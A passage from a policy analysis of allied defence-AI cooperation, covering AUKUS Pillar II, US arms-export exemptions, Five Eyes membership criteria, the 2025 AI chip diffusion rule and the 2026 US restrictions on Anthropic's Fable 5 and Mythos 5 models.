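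At a later hearing, Air Marshal Tim Jones said of the trials, "We are not scaling these things yet." MPs complained that companies were spending money on guesses about what the three governments wanted to buy. In April 2026 the House of Commons Defence Committee concluded that progress on Pillar II had been "inadequate" and that it was "rapidly losing credibility", according to a summary of the committee's *8th Report* (2026). The committee had questioned Lovegrove in private as well as in public, but the private session was only "official-sensitive", well below secret, so members may not have learned of the most closely guarded projects.

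The British defence secretary, John Healey, largely accepted the criticism a month later, saying of AUKUS that "we talked too much and delivered too little" and that this had changed. In the newest independent assessment, *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), the Australian think tank ASPI credits Pillar II with important mechanisms for cooperation and experiment, but expects governments to judge it in the end by what it delivers.

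The critics have the better case on equipment in service, because no public evidence shows that all three forces routinely use an AI system they built together. The sonobuoy algorithms come closest. However, the three have now let one another process their submarine-hunting data on working aircraft, which navies rarely allow, so it is wrong to claim that Pillar II has produced nothing.

### The first signature project

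Healey was speaking on 30 May 2026 in Singapore, where the three defence ministers announced Pillar II's first "signature project". It will develop payloads (such as sensors, navigation equipment or weapons) and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with delivery starting in 2027. The ministers intend the payloads for tasks including protecting seabed infrastructure, surveillance, strikes, clearing mines and hunting submarines, according to the US Department of War's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defense Ministers' Meeting*.

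The UK Government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) sets out two phases. In the first, each country develops payloads for a different kind of effect, which the others can fit to their vehicles. In the second, the three countries design and produce payloads together. Nockels said that in the first phase Australia would concentrate on equipment its national programme was already considering, and would use companies it already worked with. The 2027 deliveries will therefore test whether one country's payload works in another's vehicle, but will show little about whether the three can design one together.

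It is also unclear how much of the project is AI. The fact sheet promises shared standards and common control systems but does not mention AI. The project probably uses some, because radio barely penetrates seawater, so a submerged vehicle often has to steer and interpret its sensors without help. Britain has promised £150 million, according to *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project*, an analysis by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

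### Who may trade without a licence

A company that exports American military technology normally needs a licence from the US State Department under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Since 1 September 2024, an exemption has allowed most of this technology to move among the three AUKUS countries without a licence. The department issued the final version on 30 December 2025 in the Federal Register (2025). Britain's matching arrangement is an open general licence, a standing permission that covers many exports, and Australia's is a 2024 change to its defence trade law.

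Every party to a transaction has to qualify. An American company must be registered with the State Department's defence trade office and not barred from receiving licences. A British or Australian company has to become an "Authorized User" by agreeing to compliance terms and passing a government review. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, highlights a change in the final rule, which now also names British and Australian national government departments as eligible.

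The State Department counted over 700 British and Australian Authorized Users in December 2025. Six months later, Nockels reported that about 620 Australian organisations had registered and that their licence-free exports were worth more than A$460 million. The two counts come from different dates, but they suggest that British firms have been slower to join. The Defence Committee wants more British companies, especially small ones, to use the reforms.

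The AUKUS exemption covers transfers within the three countries' physical territory. Companies asked the State Department to extend it to places where the three armed forces deploy. The department replied that the underlying law did not allow this, but it added a separate exemption for re-exports, retransfers and temporary imports that support those forces. The AUKUS exemption does not include Canada, which has an older exemption of its own.

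The United States keeps control over its technology after a partner receives it. A British firm that receives a sensor under the exemption needs the State Department's authorisation to sell it to Norway. The firm also needs authorisation to sell a product it makes from American technical data received under the exemption. This resembles the third-party rule for intelligence, and it means a partner can spend years developing a product and still need Washington's consent to export it.

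A related exemption allows Australian and British employees who also hold another nationality to receive classified American defence articles, provided they have a security clearance equivalent to at least the American Secret level and the transfer meets the rule's other criteria. This matters to AI teams because they often recruit internationally.

### What stays excluded

The exemption does not cover anything on the Excluded Technology List, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126*. The list has no separate entry for AI. It is organised by weapon, sensor or vehicle, and most entries also exclude the technical data and services "directly related" to the item. An AI system's status therefore depends largely on its purpose, so the exemption may cover a model that plans truck maintenance but not one built for an excluded sensor.

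Several entries affect military AI:

- **Submarine detection.** The list excludes certain acoustic systems for detecting and tracking submarines, with their technical data, even when they are unclassified.
- **Intelligence electronics.** Classified electronic systems built for intelligence work are excluded, and so are the classified data and services that go with them.
- **Undersea vehicles.** The list excludes design methods, engineering analysis and manufacturing know-how for parts used only in classified payloads or in classified techniques that make an uncrewed vehicle harder to detect.
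- **Missiles and large drones.** Most items that the Missile Technology Control Regime covers are excluded. Under this international arrangement, governments restrict exports of missiles and of drones that could carry heavy weapons.
- **New technology.** Anything in the munitions list's miscellaneous category is excluded unless the State Department has specifically cleared it.

The first entry may well cover some of the technology behind the sonobuoy algorithms. But governments can share technology through other legal routes, and they appear to have done so here, since British algorithms processed data aboard American aircraft in December 2023, nine months before the exemption took effect. The exemption probably matters more to companies that want to sell to another partner, or work with its firms, outside an established government project.

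The entry on undersea vehicles could hinder the signature project. Squire Patton Boggs warn that the most sensitive work on payloads may need ordinary licences. The wording is aimed at know-how, so one partner might find it easier to buy another's finished payload than to help design a new one. The problem would then arise in the project's second phase, when joint design is supposed to begin.

Technology excluded from the exemption can still be transferred under a licence. Over three months the State Department compared licence requests for Australia and Britain with the list of excluded technologies and found that about 18% would have been ineligible for the exemption. It processed those requests in an average of 16.6 days. That delay is tolerable for a shipment of parts, but it would be more awkward for a team that retrained a model every week if each change needed separate permission.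 However, one agreement can cover continuing work.

At the Singapore meeting, the ministers promised to take "expeditious and practical steps" to narrow the list. When Squire Patton Boggs wrote about the meeting, the US government had published no amendment, and the old restrictions still applied. Some changes may need Congress to act. Nockels said Australia was lobbying for the 2027 defence authorisation act to ease restrictions on items covered by the missile control regime.

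There are other barriers besides licences. According to Nockels, companies and partner governments have consistently named cyber security standards as one of the more pressing, because each country accredits systems in its own way. Security clearances can cause similar problems for staff. The engineering firm Mott MacDonald told the Defence Committee that an expert who loses a clearance while supporting an AUKUS partner cannot do useful professional work back home until it is restored.

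### Wider groupings: NATO and the AI Partnership for Defense

NATO has 32 members and decides by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Its defence ministers adopted an AI strategy in October 2021 with six principles for responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability means, among other things, that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. NATO revised the strategy in July 2024 to account for generative AI and called for an alliance-wide network to test AI systems.

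The principles set out how members should use military AI but do not require them to share data or models with allies, which is probably why 32 governments could accept them. The principles are still useful in practice, because countries that test for reliability in similar ways have more reason to trust each other's systems in a joint operation.

NATO also buys AI tools collectively. In March 2025 its communications and information agency acquired a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters responsible for NATO's military operations. The system combines data from many sources to help staff follow events, make plans and select targets. NATO says it took six months to go from setting the requirement to acquiring the system.

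NATO's purchase was far quicker than anything comparable in AUKUS, mainly because the product already existed. No member had to reveal how its own models worked. Members still have to decide which of their intelligence to put into the system, and the releasability rules still apply. If members hold back their best material, the system will be less informative than it could be.

The AI Partnership for Defense is a looser group. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center founded it in September 2020 with defence officials from 13 countries: Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Israel, Japan, Norway, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore joined the following year, bringing the total to 16. New Zealand was the only Five Eyes country outside it.

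Officials used the partnership to compare approaches to questions such as ethics, data and staff training. It has no publicly known product like the sonobuoy software. The Pentagon merged the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center into a new office in 2022, and it is unclear whether the partnership is still active in 2026.

These cases fit the idea that sharing becomes shallower as a group grows. The three AUKUS countries share sensor data, models and test results, the 16 members of the AI Partnership for Defense compared policies, and NATO's 32 members agreed on principles and bought a product. But AUKUS had advantages besides its size, since its members already exchanged secret intelligence and flew the same patrol aircraft. Smaller groups also don't always achieve more. NATO has twice as many members as the partnership but has produced more, probably because it has a permanent staff, a purchasing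 agency and a military headquarters that needed the software.

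## Which countries are let in, which are left out, and why?

The Five Eyes have admitted no new member since 1956, and AUKUS still consists of the three countries that founded it in 2021. Both groups work with other countries, but only on individual subjects or projects. Officials say they choose these partners by what a country can contribute and how well it protects secrets, and the record mostly supports this. These criteria explain full membership much less well, because the Five Eyes chose one another in the 1940s and 1950s and have not had to reapply since.

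### What members look for

The Five Eyes publish no entry requirements, so the closest thing to official criteria comes from AUKUS. In April 2024 the British defence secretary, Grant Shapps (2024), told Parliament that the three governments would consider a potential Pillar II partner's technological innovation, financing, industrial strengths, ability to protect sensitive information, and effect on peace and stability in the Indo-Pacific. He gave no weights or thresholds, which leaves the governments free to favour almost any close ally.

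What a country could contribute mattered in AUKUS. Fonseka's *NZ not first in line for Aukus, US says Japan the priority* reports that Bonnie Jenkins, a senior US State Department official, confirmed that the partners would consult Japan before New Zealand or Canada. Japan's defence industry is far larger than New Zealand's, and this outweighed New Zealand's membership of the Five Eyes. The Five Eyes members had required a smaller contribution from New Zealand in 1956.

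There is good evidence that members care about leaks, at least when outsiders are responsible. The NSA cut off Indian agencies that had leaked its material. But members have leaked too. Edward Snowden took a vast number of NSA files in 2013, and Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer, sold allied secrets to Russia for more than four years before his arrest in 2012. Neither the United States nor Canada lost its place. This is a double standard, though members can defend it because they have decades of experience of how the others investigate leaks and repair the damage.

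*How Might Japan Join the Five Eyes?*, an early 2023 essay by John Hemmings for the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the most detailed account of the legal and technical requirements. He sorts the "five eye standards" into three groups. A candidate needs a single vetting process for everyone who handles secrets, including some people in industry and the members of parliament who oversee the intelligence services. It needs one classification system for all ministries, because an official cannot safely forward a document to a ministry that grades secrets differently. It also needs common procedures and cyber security practices before its staff can use the networks on which the five exchange secret and top-secret material. Hemmings thinks it would be enough to approximate these standards, and compares the process to the reforms that eastern European states made before they joined NATO.

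Compatible equipment seems to matter less. The AUKUS software for finding submarines runs on the P-8A, an aircraft that New Zealand flies and Canada has ordered. Japan still came first, although it hunts submarines with its own aircraft, the Kawasaki P-1.

Political alignment is harder to measure. *AUKUS Pillar 2*, Adam Broinowski's briefing for the Australian Parliament, describes criteria based on "shared strategic culture" and similar military strategies. In practice, members expect a partner to see the same threats and to stay on their side after an election.

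The last criterion is a habit of sharing. Many Pillar II projects grew out of The Technical Cooperation Program, an older framework for defence research among the Five Eyes countries. The Diplomat's *Why AUKUS Will Not Become JAUKUS* (2024) gives this as the reason people so often mention Canada and New Zealand as candidates, although Japan's technology is more advanced. A newcomer can pass a secrecy law in a year, but it needs the members' permission to start sharing with them and develop the habit.

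### Japan

Japan has come closer to the Five Eyes than any other outsider in Asia. When the five began working with Japan, France and South Korea on intelligence about North Korea, a US government source called Tokyo nearly a "sixth eye", Julian Ryall reported. That "Five Eyes plus" framework did not make the three countries full members. Taro Kono, then Japan's defence minister, said in 2020 that his country was eager to do more. The case for Japan rests largely on its closeness to China, North Korea and the Taiwan Strait. *The Sixth Eye*, a 2026 analysis from the American Security Project, also credits it with sophisticated signals intelligence.

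The strongest objection to including Japan has been the weak security of its networks. The Washington Post reported in August 2023 that the NSA had found Chinese military hackers deep inside Japan's classified defence systems in late 2020. General Paul Nakasone, then head of the NSA, flew to Tokyo to warn the government. According to the newspaper, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, later told Japanese officials that plans to share more military data could slow down if they did not secure their networks better. Members rarely state a condition for access so plainly. The Japanese government said it had not confirmed any leak of secret information.

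Japan's laws were a second obstacle. A 2013 secrecy law protected information on defence, diplomacy, espionage and terrorism, but nearly everyone cleared under it was an official. Since 16 May 2025, another law has extended clearances to economic security, including critical infrastructure and supply chains. Company employees can now apply through their employers and undergo background checks, and those who leak information face up to five years in prison. The newer law is probably more useful for cooperation on AI, because most of the engineers who build and defend AI systems work for companies.

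Sanae Takaichi's government then turned to the intelligence services. On 27 May 2026 the Diet, Japan's parliament, created a National Intelligence Council and a central office to serve it. *Japan's 2026 Intelligence Reform* (2026), from the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA), ranks this among the few major overhauls of Japanese intelligence since the Second World War. Previously, the office that coordinated intelligence had no legal power to make ministries hand over their reports. A foreign service that gave a secret to one Japanese agency therefore could not assume that the others would see it, or that Japan's assessments drew on everything its agencies knew.

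Two further steps are more contentious. The government planned an anti-spy law for later in 2026, according to RUSI's *Re-Establishing Japan’s Intelligence Capability*. The British analysis expects a harder debate over this law because counter-espionage operates inside Japanese society and governments could abuse it. Human rights groups had already objected. Human Rights Watch's *Joint Letter to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi on Japan's Anti-Espionage Law* (2026), which 15 organisations signed, argued in April that international law requires any such law to be clear. The ruling coalition has also agreed to study setting up a separate foreign intelligence agency, according to *Japan Moves to Centralize Intelligence amid Mounting Strategic Challenges*.

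Observers disagree on how close these reforms will bring Japan to joining such groups. An Australian analyst who had argued in 2023 that weak espionage laws ruled Japan out of Pillar II wrote in The Strategist's *Under Takaichi, JAUKUS is increasingly plausible* (2026) that the planned changes might provide the legal alignment that was missing. But *Australia should welcome Japan’s intelligence restructure*, also in The Strategist, finds no evidence that Five Eyes membership is on the agenda, or that Japan needs it, given how well existing cooperation works.

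That second view seems right for now. Hemmings supports Japanese membership but doubts that Tokyo would want everything that comes with it, because the five also cooperate on policing, immigration and borders through many separate agreements. If Japan mainly wants American intelligence on China, it can get more through its alliance with the United States. It has also been wary of belonging, and once turned down a place in the NSA's Pacific group.

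Japan takes part in individual AUKUS projects but is not a member. When the partners opened consultations in April 2024, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called Japan a "natural candidate" for joint projects but added, "What is not proposed is to expand the membership of Aukus" (quoted in SCMP, *Aukus fallout*). That September, Biden, Albanese and Starmer chose the first subject for joint work, making Japanese uncrewed vessels work with those of the three members (*Joint Statement by President Biden, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese of Australia*, 2024).

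Two trials followed in 2025. In one, the four countries used a secure link to launch an uncrewed aircraft from thousands of kilometres away, and the aircraft then collected targeting data for all of them, according to the Royal Navy. In the other, they used sound to give an underwater vehicle new tasks without bringing it to the surface, the Australian Department of Defence reported. Both trials tested communication between machines, which lets Japan take part without seeing how the members' own AI works. Japan also remains outside the AUKUS licence exemption. The three defence ministers announced their first signature project in May 2026, apparently with no role for Japan (Australian Submarine Agency, *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore*, 2026).

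### South Korea and Canada

In September 2024, the AUKUS leaders said they were consulting South Korea, Canada and New Zealand about Pillar II. None of the three has since announced a project. When the Australian official in charge reviewed the year's unclassified work in June 2026, Japan was the only outside participant he mentioned.

South Korea has much to offer, and Broinowski lists its defence AI centre, AI-powered surveillance, robotics and growing arms exports, some to Australia. But he notes that South Korea, like Japan, would need strict legal frameworks for sensitive technology. He warned in 2024 that President Yoon Suk Yeol's weakened position made participation uncertain, and within a year Yoon had declared martial law and lost office. In 2025 Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, raised the concern that South Korea's focus on North Korea could distract the group from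 China.

South Korea has had serious leaks as well. In January 2025 a military court sentenced an employee of its defence intelligence command to 20 years in prison for selling information about undercover agents to a suspected Chinese agent. The leaks have not made South Korea unpopular in Washington. According to a Nikkei report cited in The Nightly's *Pentagon AUKUS report*, a draft US defence strategy praised South Korea and Israel as "model allies" but did not give Australia that label. Such praise evidently doesn't determine membership, since Australia belongs to both groups and South Korea to neither.

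Canada is the opposite case. It meets every test of secrecy and established cooperation, because it has exchanged intelligence with all three AUKUS countries for decades as a member of the Five Eyes. It also has its own exemption from American arms export rules. Its difficulty is political, because even a country with clearance for nearly everything the members know needs all three governments to support its entry. RANE, a risk consultancy, reported in *U.S. Review of AUKUS Pillar I Puts Pact on Shaky Ground* (2025) that Australia was sponsoring Canada's entry into Pillar II but that Washington might object.

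### New Zealand

New Zealand belongs to the Five Eyes but not to AUKUS, and it has not decided whether to join AUKUS Pillar II. In June 2025 its government was "yet to be invited" to do so (RNZ, 2025). The New Zealand Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS Pillar II* (2025), a briefing to ministers the following month, describes two rounds of talks in Canberra since October 2024 and work to narrow down possible projects. The budget contained no money for Pillar II because ministers had not decided to take part. Macaulay (2026) wrote in *Is NZ defence and intelligence policy aligning with AUKUS* that the government was still only assessing the idea in February 2026, even as it strengthened its security partnerships and expanded its forces.

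The main obstacle to New Zealand joining AUKUS is nuclear propulsion. New Zealand bars nuclear-powered ships from its waters, which led the United States to restrict intelligence sharing with it in 1985. Pillar II does not include submarines, so New Zealand could join it without changing its law, and Prime Minister Christopher Luxon said in June 2026 that the country had considered a non-nuclear role. The opposition Labour Party rejects the distinction between the pillars. Its leader, Chris Hipkins, told reporters that AUKUS was "ultimately designed" to bring nuclear-powered submarines into the Pacific, according to Asia Pacific Report. He ruled out joining either pillar in Scoop's *A Labour Government Will Not Join AUKUS*.

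Defence spending is another source of tension. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, accused New Zealand and other countries of "freeloading" on American defence. Luxon disagreed, though his government is on course to double defence spending to 2% of GDP.

On 6 June 2026, Prime Ministers Albanese and Luxon said in *Australia-New Zealand Leaders' Meeting 2026* (2026) that AUKUS strengthened regional security and that their two countries needed a close relationship on AI, but they announced no New Zealand role in Pillar II. Later that month the United States invited New Zealand to a summit of Pax Silica, its grouping on AI supply chains, but only as an observer, according to MFAT's *New Zealand invited to attend Pax Silica Summit as an observer* (2026).

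New Zealand's November election has again delayed an answer. Luxon's coalition lost its majority and needs the small Opportunity Party to form a government, as The Irish Times' *Ruling coalition fails to win majority in New Zealand election* (2026) reported on 27 November. Until a government is formed, nobody can accept or decline an invitation.

### France and Germany

France and Germany have both sought closer ties with the United States, but both sets of talks stalled over whether the two sides would stop spying on each other. In 2010 Dennis Blair, the US Director of National Intelligence, sought a written agreement with France to limit espionage on each other's soil. The White House rejected it, and American press accounts of Blair's departure that May discussed the disagreement.

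Germany asked for similar assurances in 2013, after reports that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. The negotiations had failed by early 2014. President Obama then said at a joint press conference with the French president in Washington, "There's no country where we have a no-spy agreement." If that is accurate, France and Germany were asking for a formal promise that even the British do not have. The Five Eyes are widely believed to refrain from targeting one another by custom, which is hard to offer a newcomer in writing.

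AUKUS made matters worse with France. Australia cancelled a large contract for French submarines when it announced the partnership in 2021, and France temporarily withdrew its ambassadors from Canberra and Washington. France and Germany still cooperate a good deal with the Five Eyes. Both belong to the Fourteen Eyes, France has worked with the Five Eyes on North Korea, and Germany has co-signed more of the joint AI guidance than any other outsider. Both lack a settled understanding with Washington about who may spy on whom, though it would be hard to argue that either lacks the technical ability or the laws to protect secrets.

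### India and Israel

India shows how much a country can share without being a member. Between 2016 and 2020 it signed agreements with the United States on military logistics, secure communications and geospatial data, which can help guide missiles and drones. But India buys major weapons from Russia, including the S-400 air defence system, and avoids formal alliances. If India joined, existing members would have to worry about Russian technicians working near equipment that receives allied data.

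A worse problem arose in September 2023, when Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, said there were credible allegations linking Indian government agents to the killing of a Sikh activist near Vancouver. India denied it. The American ambassador in Ottawa later confirmed that intelligence shared among the Five Eyes had contributed to Trudeau's statement. The five were by then using their partnership to investigate India, which some American legislators had wanted to consider for membership two years earlier.

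Israel probably receives more sensitive American intelligence than most members of the wider circles. A 2009 memorandum, leaked by Snowden and published by The Guardian in 2013, provided for the NSA to give its Israeli counterpart raw intercepts that NSA analysts had not yet screened for Americans' communications. But another leaked document described Israel's intelligence service as one of the most aggressive in spying on the United States. Both governments appear to accept this spying as part of the relationship. A bilateral arrangement suits them because the Americans can decide item by item what to share, and the other four Five Eyes members do not have to trust Israel as much.

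### The 2021 proposal in the US House

American legislators have made one formal attempt to raise the question of enlarging the Five Eyes. In 2021, during work on the annual defence bill, a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee wanted the Director of National Intelligence to report by May 2022 on the benefits and risks of adding Japan, South Korea, India and Germany to the group. The drafters argued that the main threats now came from China and Russia, and that the five should "expand the circle of trust to other like-minded democracies".

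The text requested a study and did not commit the government to invite anyone. No such study has become public, and none of the four countries has joined. In September 2021, while the House was still working on the bill, the Biden administration announced AUKUS, a new group made up entirely of Five Eyes members. The proposal is good evidence that some members of Congress thought the old list was out of date, but it is not good evidence that the intelligence services agreed.

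### A published list: the AI chip rule of January 2025

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that divided the world into three tiers for buying advanced AI chips. The rule came close to publicly ranking friendly countries, which governments seldom do. It also introduced the first US controls on exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models.

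Eighteen places could buy chips largely without limits: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The bottom tier, which included China and Russia, could buy almost none. Every other country had a national allowance of roughly 50,000 advanced chips for 2025 to 2027. Small orders did not count towards it, and companies or governments could qualify for more by accepting security conditions.

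The department said it favoured these governments mainly because they had measures to stop chips from reaching adversaries and because their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served interests they shared with the United States. It did not publish scores, so a country in the middle tier could not tell which test it had failed.

The list closely resembles the intelligence circles. It included all 13 members of the Fourteen Eyes other than the United States, and only five other places: Finland, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The overlap does not prove that officials copied a list of intelligence partners, because rich countries with long-standing export controls would probably be strong candidates for both groups. But it suggests that old security ties and current technological importance together predicted American trust better than membership of the EU or NATO,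 since the rule left out 17 of the EU's 27 members and 19 of NATO's 32.

Poland was in the middle tier, although it spends a larger share of its economy on defence than almost any other NATO country. Israel and Switzerland were also in that tier. The Polish government protested, as did two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, who called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The split between EU members was awkward for a single market, in which a company can build a data centre in Germany to serve customers in Poland. American companies objected too. Nvidia attacked the whole rule, and Microsoft asked for better treatment of countries such as Poland, India and Israel.

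The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department said, among other reasons, that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Ranking countries publicly had given the excluded ones something to oppose together, and a new administration could easily drop the policy. This probably reinforced some officials' preference for deciding case by case and in private.

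### Who makes what AI needs

The Five Eyes would have different members if governments chose partners by their importance to AI. Advanced AI depends on several kinds of product that very few companies can make. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips beside the processor that supplies data as fast as the processor can use it.

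| Product | Leading makers | Where they are based | Five Eyes members among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | None |
| Older lithography machines | ASML, Nikon, Canon | Netherlands, Japan | None |
| Manufacture of advanced chips | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | United States |
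| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States | United States |
| Frontier models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | United States | United States |

The other four members, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, do not appear in the table. Britain is strong in AI research, chip design and model testing, but it does not make any of the products in the table on the scale of the leaders. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are each harder to replace in the supply chain than any of those four members. So is Germany, because ASML buys its mirrors from Zeiss and its lasers from Trumpf. These five suppliers were all in the top tier of the chip rule.

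This is a good argument for consulting these countries about AI, but a weak one for sending them intercepts, because an indispensable country can still leak secrets. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 64 people prosecuted for spying for China in 2024, up from 10 in 2022, and many of them had served in the armed forces. The rise may partly reflect better policing, but it also shows how hard China is trying to spy on Taiwan. The factories that make Taiwan and South Korea important to AI also make them important targets for espionage, which any new intelligence partner would have to resist.

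A company's skill is also weak evidence of its government's security. ASML disclosed in 2023 that a former employee in China had taken information about its technology. A sanitised report is enough to warn ASML and the Dutch services about the next attempt, so the case doesn't justify including the Dutch government in the Five Eyes' routine exchange of unrequested intelligence, most of which has nothing to do with lithography.

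The argument is less convincing when the intelligence is about AI itself. Suppose American agencies want to estimate how many advanced chips China can make. Engineers in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan know which machines Chinese factories have, which spare parts they lack and how well their substitutes work. The other four Five Eyes members can add little to that estimate, though they may read the finished report. The countries that supplied its best evidence may need permission to see it.

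## What happened when the United States limited allies' access to frontier models in 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving its two newest models to any foreign national. The order made no exception for Five Eyes, NATO or G7 countries. The department withdrew it 18 days later. By September the White House had asked American developers to keep new models from the British AISI until US agencies had tested them. It reportedly dropped that request in October. Both restrictions were brief, but allies had no rule they could appeal to in either case.

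### Who had Mythos before June

Anthropic announced Mythos in early April through Project Glasswing. It considered the model too dangerous for general release because of its ability to find security flaws, so it offered access only to selected companies and institutions. American agencies also had to ask for access, and Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) described talks in mid-April between the White House and the company on how they might join. The talks were awkward because the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March, after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

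The White House was trying to influence the list of recipients well before the June order. At the end of April it opposed a plan to add about 70 organisations, for a total of roughly 120, citing concerns about security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The programme still grew to about 200 firms by early June, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. The members they name, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, are all American.

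Allied governments did not have equal access at the start. Britain's AISI published an evaluation of the first version, Mythos Preview, that spring, so Britain had access almost from the beginning. The European Union was left out at first and reached an agreement for its cybersecurity agency only in early June. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was widening access to Mythos, which RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* interprets as an attempt to make amends with European organisations.

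President Trump's executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" came out on the same day. It provided for a voluntary process in which developers would show their most capable models to the US government before anyone else, including their own trusted partners. The government would have the models 30 days before a wider release, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The threshold for which models the process covers is classified, so allies could not tell from the order which models the United States would see first. The order also included an assurance that the process would not become a licensing regime.

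### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing members for defensive work. British and American government testers had helped examine Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company was disabling both models for every customer. Its older models stayed available, so Glasswing members abroad probably kept Mythos Preview but lost the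 upgrade.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. At first it gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, and the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) summarises the two weeks of testing that followed. The company concluded that several weaker models, including its competitors', could find the same software flaws, and that the Amazon technique had exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos special. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also reported that CAISI, part of the same Commerce Department, had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

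### How an export order reached offices in California

Inside the United States, the order relied on the deemed export rule. If a company in San Francisco releases controlled technology to an Indian engineer on a temporary work visa, the release counts as an export to India. The rule is based on the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, so it does not cover an Indian engineer who has become a permanent resident of the United States.

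The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally publishes a list of what it controls, but for Anthropic it used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a single company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter restricted both sending the models out of the country and releasing them to foreign nationals anywhere. The restrictions therefore covered an analyst at a bank in Paris, an Australian on a student visa in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign researchers.

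Americans also lost access to the models because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. The order took effect at once, and the company said it could not reliably check nationality in real time. An online service can usually estimate where a customer is, but location does not reveal citizenship. Blocking connections from abroad would still have left the models open to foreign nationals in the United States, and a single business account may serve thousands of staff.

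Lawyers doubted that the deemed export rule applied. The Commerce Department cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose.

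A more basic difficulty is that someone who uses a model online receives only its answers, not its weights or source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of software as not being an export when no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau authority over remote use, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that authority.

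The department's best reply would be that users can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers. This can copy some of the model's ability, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing it. But Harvard Law Review points out that an expert can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, and the deemed export rule expressly excludes that version. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation is weak grounds for treating a chatbot's answer as a controlled release. The rule probably does cover employees who work directly with a model's weights.

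Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the department's legal theory remains largely untested. Allies have reason to care more about that theory than about the 18 days the controls lasted, because if it is correct, the department can cut off the foreign users of any American model with one private letter. On a broad reading, it could do the same to other cloud services.

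### From the G7 summit to the withdrawal

When the G7 leaders met in Évian, France, a few days after the order, they were thinking about access for "trusted partners". European leaders met there with President Trump, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and other AI executives. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the order, and the meeting produced little beyond general remarks about collaboration and regulation. Trump said afterwards that he no longer regarded Anthropic as a national security threat. The White House and Anthropic were also reported to be negotiating how to judge the severity of flaws in AI models, and the other six governments had no part in those talks.

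Meanwhile the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI received no export order, but the request caused a similar delay for foreign customers.

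On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which allowed it to provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", organisations named in an annex. The letter also exempted the partners' foreign employees, in a passage quoted by Tech Policy Press, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies benefited. Fable 5 remained restricted.

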